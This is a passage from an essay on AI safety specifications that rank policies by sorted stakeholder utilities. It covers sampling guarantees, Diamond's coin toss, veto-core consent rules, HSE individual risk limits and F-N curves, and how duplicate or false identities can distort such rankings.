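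Separate lower bounds can be far too pessimistic, however. Suppose a storm will cut off one of ten districts, leaving it with a utility of 0 while the others have 1, and nobody knows which district it will be. The lower bound for every district is 0, so the bounds add up to 0, although the actual total is 9 wherever the storm strikes. If the specification concerns actual rather than expected utilities, the verifier should therefore calculate the running totals within each scenario and then take the lowest value of each across scenarios.

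### What a random sample can certify

A world model may predict the effects on one household in detail but be too slow to run for millions. The developer can then evaluate one fixed policy on a random sample of stakeholders. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) apply to simulated draws in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, bounds the sampling error. For a sample of N people, the probability is at most 2e^(−2Nε²) that, for at least one utility level, the share of the sample below that level differs from the true share by more than ε.

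The dual program turns this into a bound on running totals. Dividing it by n shows that Lk/n is the largest value, over all thresholds t, of (k/n)·t minus the average shortfall below t. The average shortfall is the area under the distribution function up to t. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, an error of at most 0.01 in that function causes an error of at most 0.01 in the area, and so in Lk/n. Setting 2e^(−2Nε²) to 0.05 and ε to 0.01 gives N = 18,445, so a sample of that many people is enough to estimate every Lk/n to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the population.

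The guarantee applies to a policy the developer chose before looking at the sample. To compare several candidates on the same data, *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) divides the permitted chance of error by the number of candidates. For 1,000 policies, this raises the required sample only to about 53,000.

The sample must also represent the conditions under which the system will operate. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a good record over a million test miles. That record may stop being informative if human drivers get used to such cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them.

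A more serious problem is that a catastrophe can barely change Lk/n. Suppose one policy gives everyone 0.9, and another gives 0.1% of people 0 and everyone else 0.9. For every k, Lk/n is at most 0.0009 lower under the second policy, which is less than a tenth of the permitted error. In a population of a million, the second policy would leave 1,000 people with nothing, yet both policies could receive the same certificate.

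This happens because Lk is divided by n. The average utility of the worst-off 0.1% is Lk/k, which is 1,000 times Lk/n. To estimate that average to within 0.01 using the same inequality, the developer would have to sample about 18 billion people.

### Sharper bounds for the worst-off

The inequality is looser than necessary near the bottom of the distribution because it allows for the same error everywhere. In a random sample, a share near 0.1% typically varies about one-sixteenth as much as a share near 50%. Snell and colleagues use the Berk–Jones statistic, which accounts for this difference, to bound the average loss in the worst part of a distribution.

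For a program that recognises objects in photographs, with losses between 0 and 1, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality could guarantee only that the average loss in the worst cases was at most 1.0, the maximum possible. The Berk–Jones method lowered this bound to 0.453, and a version that concentrates on the tail lowered it to 0.419. The actual figure was about 0.21. The bounds on the whole loss distribution also hold for weights chosen afterwards, so a developer could collect the evidence before stakeholders agree on Gini weights.

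*Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications* (Deng, Zollo and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to measures of inequality such as the Gini and Atkinson indices. These are ratios, so the method has to bound the distribution from both sides. A low index is a weak safety guarantee because it is also zero when everyone suffers the same terrible loss. A lower bound on a generalized Gini function avoids this problem.

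Recent work by Shi and colleagues tightens the guarantees for small samples. They sort the losses of 200 sampled cases, which divides the scale into 201 intervals, and show that every way of distributing a batch of new cases among these intervals is equally likely, whatever the underlying distribution. For average losses in the worst cases of an image-labelling task, their method left a gap of 0.082 between the permitted and actual loss, compared with 0.325 for the tail version of Berk–Jones. A competing method that relies on large-sample approximations kept losses within the limit in only 84% of runs, too few to meet its stated confidence.

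Economists use similar approximations to compare two distributions. *Better Off or More Apart?* (Beach, 2022) tests for sorted and generalized Lorenz dominance by comparing the average incomes of successive groups, such as tenths of the population. The standard error for the lowest tenth depends on the income at its upper end, so adding the same amount to everyone's income would increase the standard error even though the average would be no harder to estimate. This is a drawback for utilities, which often have no meaningful zero. Tenths are also too coarse to reveal much about harm to one person in a thousand.

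No statistical method can certify the minimum of a large population from a small sample. If none of 18,445 sampled people suffers a catastrophe, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.017% of all people do. In a world of 8 billion people, that allows for about 1.3 million victims. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require a sample of about 3 million people with no victims.

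A bound on L1 therefore needs an argument from the world model that covers everyone. Where that is impossible, the developer can at least sample more heavily from people likely to be at risk, such as people in households with dialysis machines. This requires knowing who those people are, even if the specification ignores identity.

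## What sorting discards

A sorted vector records how many people have each utility, but not who they are. Comparing two policies by their sorted vectors therefore discards the link between each person's utility under one policy and their utility under the other. In the running example, person 1 has utility 9 under A and 2 under B, person 2 has 1 and 6, and person 3 has 5 and 9. Sorting gives (1, 5, 9) for A and (2, 6, 9) for B, which can be matched in six ways. If the pairs are (1, 2), (5, 6) and (9, 9), nobody loses when B replaces A. In the actual case, person 1 loses 7 of their 9 units. Outcome anonymity requires us to judge all six cases alike.

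Without names, we also can't tell whether the person who lost this week lost last week too, whether the loser would have won if a coin had landed the other way, where the losers live, or which other policies they would have accepted.

### Gains and losses from a starting point

Suppose A is already in force and a developer proposes B. Person 1 would refuse. If the pairs of utilities under A and B were instead (1, 2), (5, 6) and (9, 9), nobody would have reason to refuse. Anyone who thinks a change needs the consent of those it harms will treat the two cases differently, although the sorted vectors are the same.

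Compensation raises a similar problem. In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed calling a change an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they actually do. Persons 2 and 3 gain 9 units between them, which is more than person 1 loses. If person 2 transfers 4 units to person 1 and person 3 transfers 3, B becomes (9, 2, 6), the rearrangement that Pareto-dominates A. An outcome-anonymous ranking counts B as equally good with or without this compensation, so it gives a developer who relies on it no reason to compensate person 1.

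The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to this whole way of judging distributions in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that whether people's holdings are just depends on how they got them. If we look only at the pattern at one moment, a world in which I have ten and you have five is as just as the reverse, even if I earned my ten and you could get ten only by stealing. In his view, person 1's claim to the 9 units depends on facts that neither a sorted nor an unsorted utility vector contains.

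The best reply is that the starting point itself needs defending. If B had come first, replacing it with A would take 5 units from person 2 and 4 from person 3, so a rule that requires everyone's consent protects whichever policy came first. Nozick's theory doesn't protect the status quo as such either, because person 1 has no claim to gains from fraud. The reply is strongest for a new AI service that nobody yet depends on, and weaker for a system that takes over an existing electricity grid, where households have bought equipment and chosen homes expecting the old rules to continue.

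The utilities can include some of the harm. If person 1 has made plans that depend on A, the disruption might lower their utility under B from 2 to 0.5. B then no longer sorted-dominates A, because its lowest utility is now below A's. This accounts for the harm to person 1, but not for any right they had to keep what they lost.

### Growth curves that follow people

Economists face the same choice when they ask whether economic growth has helped the poor. A growth incidence curve shows how fast income grew at each rank of the distribution. It compares the poorest tenth at the start with the poorest tenth at the end, even if they are different people. In *Removing the anonymity axiom in assessing pro-poor growth*, Grimm objects that such measures ignore how specific households and groups fared. A non-anonymous curve instead follows the people who started at each rank. In *Non-anonymous growth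 incidence curves, Income mobility and social welfare dominance*, Bourguignon defends this approach by arguing that social welfare should depend on both initial and final incomes.

The two curves can slope in opposite directions. Berman and Bourguignon (2023), in *On the social welfare interpretation of growth incidence curves*, drew both for Americans who were 30 to 40 years old and working full time in 1980. Between 1980 and 1990, the anonymous curve slopes upwards because incomes grew faster at the high ranks, which increased inequality. The non-anonymous curve slopes roughly downwards because earnings grew fastest on average for people who started with low earnings. Both curves are correct because many workers changed rank during the decade.

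The second curve has a built-in tendency to favour change. If two people with incomes of 10 and 11 swap incomes, the anonymous curve is flat at zero, while the non-anonymous curve shows growth of 10% for the person who started poorer and a fall of 9% for the other. The welfare test that Berman and Bourguignon derive for such curves adds up people's incomes in order of their starting rank. The running totals go from (10, 21) to (11, 21), so the swap counts as an improvement. By the same test, swapping back is also an improvement. Berman and Bourguignon prove that changes of rank never lower the average income of those who started at the bottom, and warn that the curve may give mobility too much weight.

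Tracking individuals from A to B doesn't necessarily protect person 1 either. Ordered by their starting positions under A, persons 2, 3 and 1 have running totals of 1, 6 and 15 under A, and 6, 15 and 17 under B. This comparison favours B even more strongly than Lorenz dominance does, because person 1 started at the top and their loss is therefore counted last. Such curves also average over everyone who started at the same rank, so one person's gain can hide another's severe loss. Knowing who gained and who lost is useful only if the rule also specifies how much a loss should count.

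### When the losers have something in common

Suppose four people live in the north and four in the south. Under one policy, two people in each region get 8 and the other two get 2. Under another, all the northerners get 8 and all the southerners get 2. Both policies give the sorted vector (2, 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8, 8), but the regional averages are 5 and 5 under the first policy and 8 and 2 under the second. Development economists call inequality between regional, ethnic or religious groups horizontal inequality, to distinguish it from the vertical inequality between rich and poor individuals.

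A defender of sorting can argue, as in the defence of Pareto indifference, that if living in a neglected region makes people worse off, their utilities should already be lower. If their utilities are not lower, no southerner is worse off than the northerner who would have taken their place. This is a serious reply, and critics need to explain who suffers from the pattern itself.

But the pattern also matters as evidence. A fair lottery that picked four losers from these eight people would pick all four from the same region only once in 35 draws. With ten people in each region and ten losers, this would happen about once in 92,000 draws. An auditor who finds such a result has good reason to suspect that the developer measured the southerners' utilities badly or that someone designed the policy against them. Sorting removes this evidence, so even a person who cares only about individual welfare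 has a reason to look at the labels before sorting.

A developer can also compare groups instead of individuals, as Michailidis and colleagues do in their transport experiments. If each entry is a region, the two policies become (5, 5) and (8, 2), and the first Lorenz-dominates the second. However, inequality within the regions no longer counts.

The result also depends on which groups the developer thought of. Suppose the north and the south each have two members of an ethnic majority and two of a minority, and the losers are the minority in the north and the majority in the south. Half of each region and half of each ethnic group lose, so separate checks by region and by ethnicity find no disparity, even though every minority northerner loses. Bachmann and colleagues want questions about the relative importance of groups decided democratically, for instance by a council advised by experts.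 The choice of groups should be decided the same way, because it can determine which disparities anyone is able to notice.

### The same loser every time

Suppose a weekly decision always gives one of two people a utility of 10 and the other 0. One policy always favours person 1, and another alternates between them. If we sort each week's utilities separately, both policies give (0, 10) every week. If we first add up each person's utility over ten weeks, the totals are (100, 0) and (50, 50), so alternating is better by the transfer principle.

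Defining utility over the whole period before sorting solves this problem, but the system then needs a memory of who has received what, like the one Siddique and colleagues give their learning program.

Someone still has to choose the period. If person 1 wins throughout the odd years and person 2 throughout the even ones, an annual audit will always find one big winner, while an audit every two years will find equality. Discounting later rewards also favors whoever goes first. If each week counts 0.9 times as much as the week before, endless weekly alternation gives that person about 52.6% of the total discounted reward and the other 47.4%.

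A plain total is often the wrong summary as well. *Intertemporal pro-poorness* treats mobility as an equaliser but also counts the harm of moving in and out of poverty. A household that has electricity only every other week gets half the total supply of a fully served one, but its food still spoils. Someone who depends on a dialysis machine may not survive the first week without power. The utilities to sort should therefore measure how well the whole period goes for each person, which may be much less than the sum of its parts.

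### Diamond's coin toss

Suppose the decision happens only once, so the two people can't take turns. A coin toss can decide whether the result is (10, 0) or (0, 10). Each person's expected utility is 5, but one of them will certainly end up with 0.

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond used a case like this against Harsanyi. Harsanyi assumed that society's preferences should obey the independence axiom, which implies that if two outcomes are equally good, a lottery between them is exactly as good as either. If both people count equally, (10, 0) and (0, 10) are equally good, so tossing a coin is no better than giving the prize to person 1. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives person 2 what he called a "fair shake", according to *Fairness and risk attitudes*. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* formulates very weak requirements of fair chances and finds that even these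 contradict the axiom.

At least one court has shared Diamond's intuition. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) describes the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who helped to throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the victims should have been chosen by lot, partly because everyone on board had equal rights and partly because a lottery guards against favouritism.

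A third option complicates matters. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, compares three lotteries that other economists had used to summarize the problem. In the version below, the utilities are 10 and 0:

| Option | Heads | Tails | Lowest expected utility | Expected lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 always wins | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| The coin picks one winner | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | 5 | 0 |
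| Both win or both lose | (10, 10) | (0, 0) | 5 | 5 |

Many people think the second option is better than the first, because both people have a chance, and that the third is better still, because neither ends up behind the other. If we average each person's utility over the coin toss and then look at the worst-off person, the second and third options tie. If we look at the worst-off person after each toss and then average, the first and second tie. If we rank the options by total utility, all three tie.

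*Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) proves that total utility is the same whether one averages over chance outcomes before or after combining people's utilities. A utilitarian therefore never has to choose between the two, but anyone who gives extra weight to the worse-off does. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) studies the same choice for siting a facility, where one can minimize either the largest expected cost to anyone (ex ante) or the expected value of the largest cost (ex post). Michailidis and colleagues, like Siddique and colleagues, average first, so their criteria count a coin toss for the prize as perfectly equal.

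### Would we have to toss again?

Fleurbaey recounts that Peter Hammond defended Harsanyi's approach in 1983 by requiring a planner's decisions to be consistent over time. Diamond's view seems to violate this requirement. If tossing a coin is better than giving the prize to person 1, then tossing again must still be better after the coin lands in person 1's favour. We would have to keep tossing, and nobody would ever receive the prize.

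Epstein and Segal give an example where something like this happens. Two people need one indivisible unit of health care, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and there are two units of money to divide. To each person, one unit of money is worth 2 and two units are worth 3. A planner who maximizes the product of expected utilities will toss a coin for the health care and give each person one unit of money, so each expects 7 and the product is 49. But once person 1 has won, keeping to the plan gives utilities of 12 and 2, with a product of 24. Giving all the money to person 2 gives 10 and 3, with a product of 30, so the planner will break the promise that made the original plan fair.

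Their solution is to take past chances into account. Before the toss, both people had an equal claim, but person 2 has since had a chance and lost, so the argument for another toss no longer applies. They show how to update the planner's formula after each random event so that the planner never has reason to abandon the plan. This is coherent, but it again requires memory, now of the chances people had as well as the benefits they received. An AI system that recalculates from the current situation alone would abandon the plan.

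Harsanyi replied in 1975 that lotteries do nothing for fairness. Even if they did, he asked, why should a lottery run by officials be fairer than the natural lottery of birth, which already gave everybody a chance? Epstein and Segal answer that their principle favours a coin toss only between options that are equally good for society at that point, so if nature has already tossed the coin, another toss may not help. That avoids the absurd conclusion, but it doesn't determine which past accidents count as a fair chance. A person born with a serious illness might reasonably deny that their birth gave them one.

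Harsanyi also argued that people should follow higher standards of rationality when they act for society than when they act in their private affairs. Sen replied that higher standards need not include the independence axiom. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) adds that people should arguably be more careful with risk when they act for others than when they act for themselves, which Harsanyi's assumptions don't allow.

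### The sealed envelope

Fleurbaey offers a better defence of looking at outcomes first. Suppose a sealed envelope contains the winner's name. If the name is person 1, we have the first option in the table. If it is person 2, an impartial judge will consider the result equally good. The judge therefore knows, without opening the envelope, that its contents make no difference. The same is true of a coin toss, since one person is bound to win and the other to lose, and an impartial judge doesn't need to know who wins.

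On this view, the toss seems better only because we suspect that person 1 got the prize through connections. If an earlier toss had picked person 1, we would have no complaint. This is a strong argument against the idea that uncertainty is valuable in itself. But person 2 can still point out that before the toss, nobody had decided against them. A judge who counts only how many people win has assumed from the start that this doesn't matter.

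Fleurbaey takes the intuition seriously and suggests that a person's prospects can be part of how well their life goes, because hope and security are worth something. Suppose we add a fifth of each person's expected utility to their final utility. When person 1 always wins, person 2 still has 0. When the coin picks one winner, the loser has 0 + 1 = 1. When both win or both lose, each has 11 or 1. The expected lowest utilities are now 0, 1 and 6, which is the order most people find intuitive, and we still sort after the toss. Fleurbaey also discusses an alternative, a weighted sum of the two approaches. With equal weights on the last two columns of the table, the scores are 0, 2.5 and 5.

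Counting people's prospects works only if having those prospects affects their lives. A loser who never hears about the toss gets no hope from it. Fleurbaey replies that the judge might count the effects the toss would have had on well-informed people, but then the number no longer describes anyone's actual well-being.

### Choosing between expectations and outcomes

Averaging each person's utility over the coin toss before sorting respects what people want for themselves in advance. If the alternative to the toss is a sure 4 for each person, both would rather have the toss, but a rule that maximizes the lowest utility after the toss picks the sure 4, much as in Nebel's example of two plans. Fleurbaey proves that such conflicts cannot always be avoided, because no impartial ranking can respect all unanimous preferences between lotteries, favor equality, and match the verdict of a judge who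 knows how the coin will land whenever that verdict can be predicted before the toss.

He would give up the unanimous preferences. He and Alex Voorhoeve argue that agreement matters once the uncertainty is gone, and by then one of the two people will wish they had refused. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) applies this reasoning to algorithms that score differently on different measures of fairness and accuracy. Two algorithms may have equally good expected scores on every measure, although only one of them risks a terrible result on some measure. The paper also finds merit in the opposite view, that agreement in advance matters because it gives every interest equal consideration while nobody knows what will happen.

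Many small decisions make the choice less important. If a fresh coin toss decides each of ten weekly prizes, the expected totals are (50, 50), but the lower total averages only 37.7, and there is a 1 in 512 chance that one of the two gets nothing. After 1,000 weeks, the lower total averages more than 97% of an equal share. Taking turns still does better because it guarantees equal totals after every second week, but it relies on the prizes being the same. In *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026), goods of different values arrive one by one, and the algorithm must give each away before seeing the next. Randomizing can make the expected shares exactly fair, but if every possible outcome has to meet a fairness standard, a random algorithm can guarantee no more than a deterministic one.

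Sorting after the event can produce alarming results for catastrophes. Suppose being alive counts as 1 and being dead as 0, in a population of a million. If one person is certain to die, the lowest utility is 0. If there is a 99% chance that everyone dies, the expected lowest utility is 0.01. A rule that maximizes the expected lowest utility would therefore rank a 99% chance of extinction above one certain death. The standard Gini weights produce a much smaller bias in the same direction. They rank any chance of extinction below about 2 in a million, or almost two expected deaths, above one certain death. Averaging each person's utility across outcomes before sorting removes the bias if a lottery picks the victim, but not if everyone knows in advance who will die.

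A shared disaster creates no inequality. Fleurbaey notes that many people would prefer one certain death to a 50% chance of two deaths, which conflicts with any aversion to unequal outcomes. He suspects that part of this preference is an illusion, since few people would apply it to small losses of money. But he accepts it where many deaths together prevent future people from existing, as extinction would. A developer who sorts utilities after the event should therefore include future people among the stakeholders or set a separate limit on the chance of extinction.

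### Scattered objections and united minorities

Finally, sorting discards information about what people would have preferred instead. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should consent to before anyone picks one. Their work is part of ASPAI, the ARIA-funded project on combining safety preferences. Each person reports a utility for every option and a threshold above which they find an option acceptable. Their rule then returns a set of acceptable options, which may be empty.

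Simply counting approvals cannot distinguish objectors who agree on nothing else from a united minority. The same is true of sorting, as two groups of ten people show. Each person approves of options that give them at least 5:

| Person | Shared objection: W, X, Y, Z | Separate objections: W, X, Y, Z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 6, 6, 6 | 2, 1, 6, 6 |
| 2 | 2, 6, 6, 6 | 2, 6, 1, 6 |
| 3 | 2, 6, 6, 6 | 2, 6, 6, 1 |
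| 4 | 8, 1, 6, 6 | 8, 6, 6, 6 |
| 5 | 8, 6, 1, 6 | 8, 6, 6, 6 |
| 6 | 8, 6, 6, 1 | 8, 6, 6, 6 |
| 7 to 10 | 8, 6, 6, 6 | 8, 6, 6, 6 |

In both groups, three people have a utility of 2 under W and seven have 8. Under each of the other three options, one person has 1 and nine have 6. Each of the four options therefore has the same sorted utility vector and the same number of approvals in both groups. But persons 1, 2 and 3 all rank W last in the first group, while in the second each of them ranks a different one of the other three options last.

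Dong and colleagues propose the disapproval veto core, which adapts a voting rule the economist Hervé Moulin developed in the early 1980s. A coalition blocks an option if none of its members approves of the option and the share of the menu that they all strictly prefer to it is greater than 1 minus the coalition's share of the population. An option receives consent if no coalition blocks it.

In the first group, persons 1 to 3 are 30% of the population, so to block W they must agree that more than 70% of the menu is better than W. They agree on three of the four options, or 75%, so they block it. In the second group, no option is better than W for all three. Any two of them agree on one option, but they would need to agree on more than 80% of the menu, and one person alone would need to prefer more than 90% of it to W. W therefore receives consent.

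The rule treats people symmetrically, since it would give the same result if persons 1 and 7 exchanged all their answers. But it requires a record of which answers came from the same person. Numbered ballots can provide this without names. If a developer stores only the sorted utilities for each option, nobody can reconstruct the coalitions afterwards.

The threshold makes a coalition's veto power proportional to its size. A united 30% of the population can exclude up to about 30% of the menu, whatever the others want. Moulin showed that no rule can give every coalition more than its proportional share without sometimes excluding everything. Unlike sorting, the rule doesn't require comparing utilities between people, because it uses only each person's own ranking and threshold.

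### What five datasets showed

Proportional vetoes alone let through very unpopular options, so Dong and colleagues also propose an approval-weighted version. It divides the size of the objecting coalition by the number of people who approve of the option instead of by the whole population. When objectors outnumber supporters, this ratio exceeds 1, and the objectors can block the option even if they agree on no alternative. Small minorities keep roughly proportional veto power.

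They tested these rules on five datasets. One, CoVal, contains 319 cases in which people ranked four AI responses to ethical questions and could mark responses as unacceptable. The others cover synthetic votes, surveys from political elections, priorities for kidney patients, and the driving dilemmas of the Moral Machine experiment. The table shows how often majority approval let through at least one option that a disapproving coalition could block:

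| Dataset | Cases | Cases with a blockable option |
|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 50 |
| Synthetic votes | 600 | 115 |
| Political elections | 9 | 0 |
| Kidney patients | 60 | 37 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 0 |

A rule that compares people's average utility with their average threshold still let through a blockable option in 27 of the 60 kidney cases and 12 of the CoVal cases. The two veto rules never did, because their definitions prevent it.

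The original veto core had the opposite weakness. In 52 CoVal cases and in every political, kidney and Moral Machine case, it accepted an option that fewer than half of the people approved of. In the median political case, 4% of voters approved of its least popular accepted option. The approval-weighted version avoided this too, again by definition. The results are useful because they show how often the conflict arises with real preferences. However, the kidney and Moral Machine data are partly artificial, because the researchers sampled the options and computed people's answers from fitted weights.

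The rules also assume that people answer truthfully, and their results depend on the menu. Whoever writes the menu can defeat the veto without changing anyone's opinion. For example, if a developer lists W twice in the first group above, persons 1 to 3 agree that three of the five options, or 60%, are better than W. They need 70% to veto W, so both copies receive consent.

A coalition's veto also doesn't depend on how badly its members fare. Three people who find W slightly unacceptable can block it as easily as three people whose lives it threatens. In a population of a million with four options, the household with the dialysis machine cannot block anything by itself. Its loss does appear in the sorted utilities, at least in the worst-off position. Neither the veto core nor a strong weight on the worst-off can replace the other, because the first protects large, united minorities and the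 second protects individuals whom nobody else joins.

### Which losses better utilities can repair

A fact that sorting discards can still affect the evaluation, but only if it changes how well off somebody is. Taking turns clearly does, because it improves the life of the person who would otherwise always lose, and a utility for the whole period reflects that. A coin toss does so only to the extent that hope and security improve people's lives.

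For the other cases, we can test whether welfare is the issue by adjusting the example until welfare is equal. Suppose that neglect lowers the southerners' utility from 2 to 1, and the government then improves their services until they have 2 again. The sorted vector is again the same as when the losers are spread across both regions. Someone who still prefers the spread-out losses rejects outcome anonymity, so better measurements would not resolve their objection. The same is true of someone who thinks person 1 has a right to the 9 units even after we count every disappointment, or who thinks a united minority should have a veto but scattered objectors with the same utilities should not.

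Subtracting something from a person's utility whenever a policy violates their rights or singles out their group can save the principle, but enough such adjustments would let any ranking pass as anonymous. The utilities would then no longer measure well-being and would only encode the ranking already chosen. Fleurbaey makes the same point about the independence axiom, which one can always rescue by describing outcomes in more detail, until it no longer rules anything out.

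## When a safety specification may ignore identity

Bachmann and colleagues doubt that anonymity is the right requirement for an AI system. People the system affects more may deserve more consideration, and a system that ignores everybody also satisfies anonymity.

Using utilities partly answers the first doubt. On a common scale, people with more at stake have larger differences between their utilities, so they can influence the result more even though the rule doesn't use their names. In Azrieli and colleagues' example with two high-stakes voters and one low-stakes voter, the best anonymous rule that only counts votes for and against a reform yields an expected total welfare of about 2.6. An anonymous rule that also uses reported stakes yields 5, and the best such rule does almost as well as the best rule without an anonymity requirement, so anonymity itself loses little welfare here. This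 result is fragile, though, because voters have reason to report their stakes truthfully only if the designer knows in advance how likely each voter is to have each level of stakes.

Pareto dominance resolves the crudest form of the second doubt, since a system that ignores everybody will sometimes choose a policy that is worse for everyone than another available policy. Bachmann and colleagues go further with their participation axiom, under which nobody should get a worse outcome by stating their preferences than by staying silent.

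Generalized Gini functions can violate this axiom. In the earlier maintenance example, two towns get 3 and 9 under schedule P, and 4 and 7 under schedule Q. With the standard Gini weights, Q wins by 4.75 to 4.5. If a third town joins, with 9.9 under P and 10 under Q, P wins by 5.77 to 5.67, even though the new town prefers Q. Adding up utilities never has this effect, because a new person always adds more to the option they prefer. A developer who uses Gini weights therefore has another reason to settle the list of stakeholders in advance and to include people who don't respond.

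### Counting deaths and limiting individual risk

Safety regulators already use measures that count victims without identifying them. An F-N curve shows the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, for each number N. Engineers use such curves for nuclear power and aviation, and ARIA expressed interest in adapting them to high-stakes AI.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace safety in Great Britain. Its 2001 publication *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if accidents that kill 50 or more people are likely more than once in 5,000 years. This limit is based on an earlier decision by ministers, who judged the risk from the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, to be just tolerable after improvements.

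HSE also limits the risk to any one individual. A worker's risk of death should not exceed 1 in 1,000 a year. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society". A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Operators must keep any risk between that level and the limit as low as reasonably practicable.

A site can satisfy either kind of limit and break the other, as three imaginary chemical plants show:

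| What happens | Highest individual risk per year | Limit broken |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 years, an accident kills the resident of the nearest house | 1 in 1,000 | Individual |
| Once in 1,000 years, an accident kills one of 100 neighbours, all equally likely | 1 in 100,000 | None |
| Once in 2,500 years, a gas cloud kills 50 of 1,000 residents, all equally likely | 1 in 50,000 | 50 deaths |

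The first two plants have the same F-N curve, although one of them concentrates all the risk on a single person. But the individual limit doesn't depend on identity either. It caps the risk of the worst-off person, whoever that is, after averaging each person's risk over all possible accidents, whereas the F-N curve counts the deaths in each accident separately. A regulator who uses both considers each person's risk before any accident happens and the number of deaths afterwards.

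HSE traces individual limits to the idea that people have "unconditional rights to certain levels of protection", whatever the benefits to others. Comparing costs with benefits sets no upper limit on what one person may have to bear, but using individual limits alone can force decisions based on unrealistic worst cases, at disproportionate cost. HSE therefore applies limits to the highest risks and mostly weighs costs against benefits below those limits. HSE (2025) is moving this framework to new web pages but does not intend to change its principles.

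The individual limits rarely decide a case, because most British industries keep risks well below them and public concern often decides the matter first. HSE notes that such concern can arise when the average risk is low but the risk falls unfairly on the young, the elderly or other vulnerable people. An AI developer who borrows these limits should therefore treat them as outer bounds rather than targets.

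### The swap test

A developer can test outcome anonymity by taking one policy, swapping two people's utilities and asking whether anything about those two people makes the result better or worse. If the answer is no for every pair, sorting the utilities is acceptable.

The entries may measure different kinds of harm. F-N curves avoid this problem by counting only deaths, but HSE finds no agreed weights even for comparing the death of a child with that of an elderly person, or for deaths from causes that people especially dread. A developer can keep a separate sorted list for each kind of harm, such as the probability of death and hours without power, and call a policy better only if it is ahead on every list. With 20 stakeholders and independent draws, this reduces the share of policy pairs that can be ranked from 9.5% with one list to 0.45% with two independent lists.

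People may also have unequal claims. HSE tolerates ten times as much risk for workers as for the public, presumably in part because workers choose the job and are paid for it. Moving a risk from a worker to a neighbour makes no difference if both groups are on a single sorted list, but it does if each group has its own list.

Prior rights and consent can matter even if people's needs are identical. Some electricity customers pay less because they have agreed that the supplier may cut them off first. If such a customer loses power for four hours while a neighbour on the ordinary tariff loses none, no agreement has been broken, but swapping their hours would break one. HSE's land-use advice also depends on what has already been built. It advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if a resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year, a tenth of the general limit for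 the public. Refusing permission costs little compared with making an existing estate safer.

The entries must also cover the whole period of use, or sorting will hide repeated losses to the same person. Limits on risk must cover the whole period too, because a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year is about 1 in 200 over 50 years. Risks also add up across systems. If 20 AI systems each expose someone to that yearly risk, the person's total risk is 1 in 500 every year.

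### Duplicates and false identities

Even if all these conditions hold, sorting works only with a correct list of stakeholders. Suppose that person 1 in the running example, who prefers policy A, manages to register twice:

| Policy | Sorted vector | Lorenz vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 5, 9, 9 | 1, 6, 15, 24 |
| B | 2, 2, 6, 9 | 2, 4, 10, 19 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 10, 15, 20 |
| D | 3, 4, 8, 8 | 3, 7, 15, 23 |

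B no longer sorted-dominates A. Lorenz dominance previously left B and C, but it now eliminates B and readmits A and D. A has the highest total.

An invented person can do more damage. If someone adds a false identity with reported utilities of 10 under A and 0 under B, the original three-person vectors become (1, 5, 9, 10) and (0, 2, 6, 9), so A sorted-dominates B. Sorting is therefore more vulnerable to false identities than the Pareto test it replaces, under which an extra entry can prevent one policy from dominating another but can never make a policy dominate one it didn't dominate before.

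In 2002, the computer scientist John Douceur described "Sybil attacks", in which an attacker uses many false identities. He argued that these attacks are practically always possible unless a central authority verifies identities. A developer who wants to ignore identities when comparing policies must therefore check them when listing the people whose utilities count.

Someone can also pad a list with real people. HSE warns that an employer could lower each worker's exposure by periodically dismissing and replacing staff. If a job carries a 1 in 200 annual risk of death and ten people share it over the year, each faces a risk of 1 in 2,000. That is within the limit for workers, but just as many people die. HSE therefore assesses the risk to a hypothetical person, such as someone who works 40 hours a week or a child who is always in the house nearest to a nuclear site. An AI developer could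 likewise attach a limit to a position, such as living at the end of a power line, so that replacing the people in that position does not affect whether the limit is met.

Removing people from the list can be as misleading as adding them. Trannoy and Weymark (2007), in *Dominance Criteria for Critical-Level Generalized Utilitarianism*, explain how generalized Lorenz curves compare populations of different sizes. The curve divides each running total by the population size, so copying everyone the same number of times leaves it unchanged. But removing the worst-off person raises it. If person 1 disappears from policy B, (2, 6, 9) becomes (6, 9) and the average rises from 5.67 to 7.5. An AI service that drives away its unhappiest users would therefore appear to improve, unless the list covers the same people under every policy, including those who leave.

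### Organisations of unequal size

Organisations often speak for stakeholders. Bachmann and colleagues describe a chatbot that helps school students choose a university programme. Education authorities want it to cover public and private institutions, parents' associations want it to mention scholarships and admission requirements, and eight institutions each want it to feature their own agenda prominently. If each of these ten entries counts once, the institutions make up 80% of the list, even if the parents' associations speak for thousands of families. The associations could increase their share by entering each regional branch separately.

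A developer can instead weight each entry by the number of people it represents. In 1997, the computer scientist Vicenç Torra introduced the weighted OWA, which combines such weights with weights for positions. If Sk is the share of the population that the k worst-off entries represent, with S0 = 0, the score is

[W(S1) − W(S0)]·x(1) + [W(S2) − W(S1)]·x(2) + … + [W(Sn) − W(Sn−1)]·x(n).

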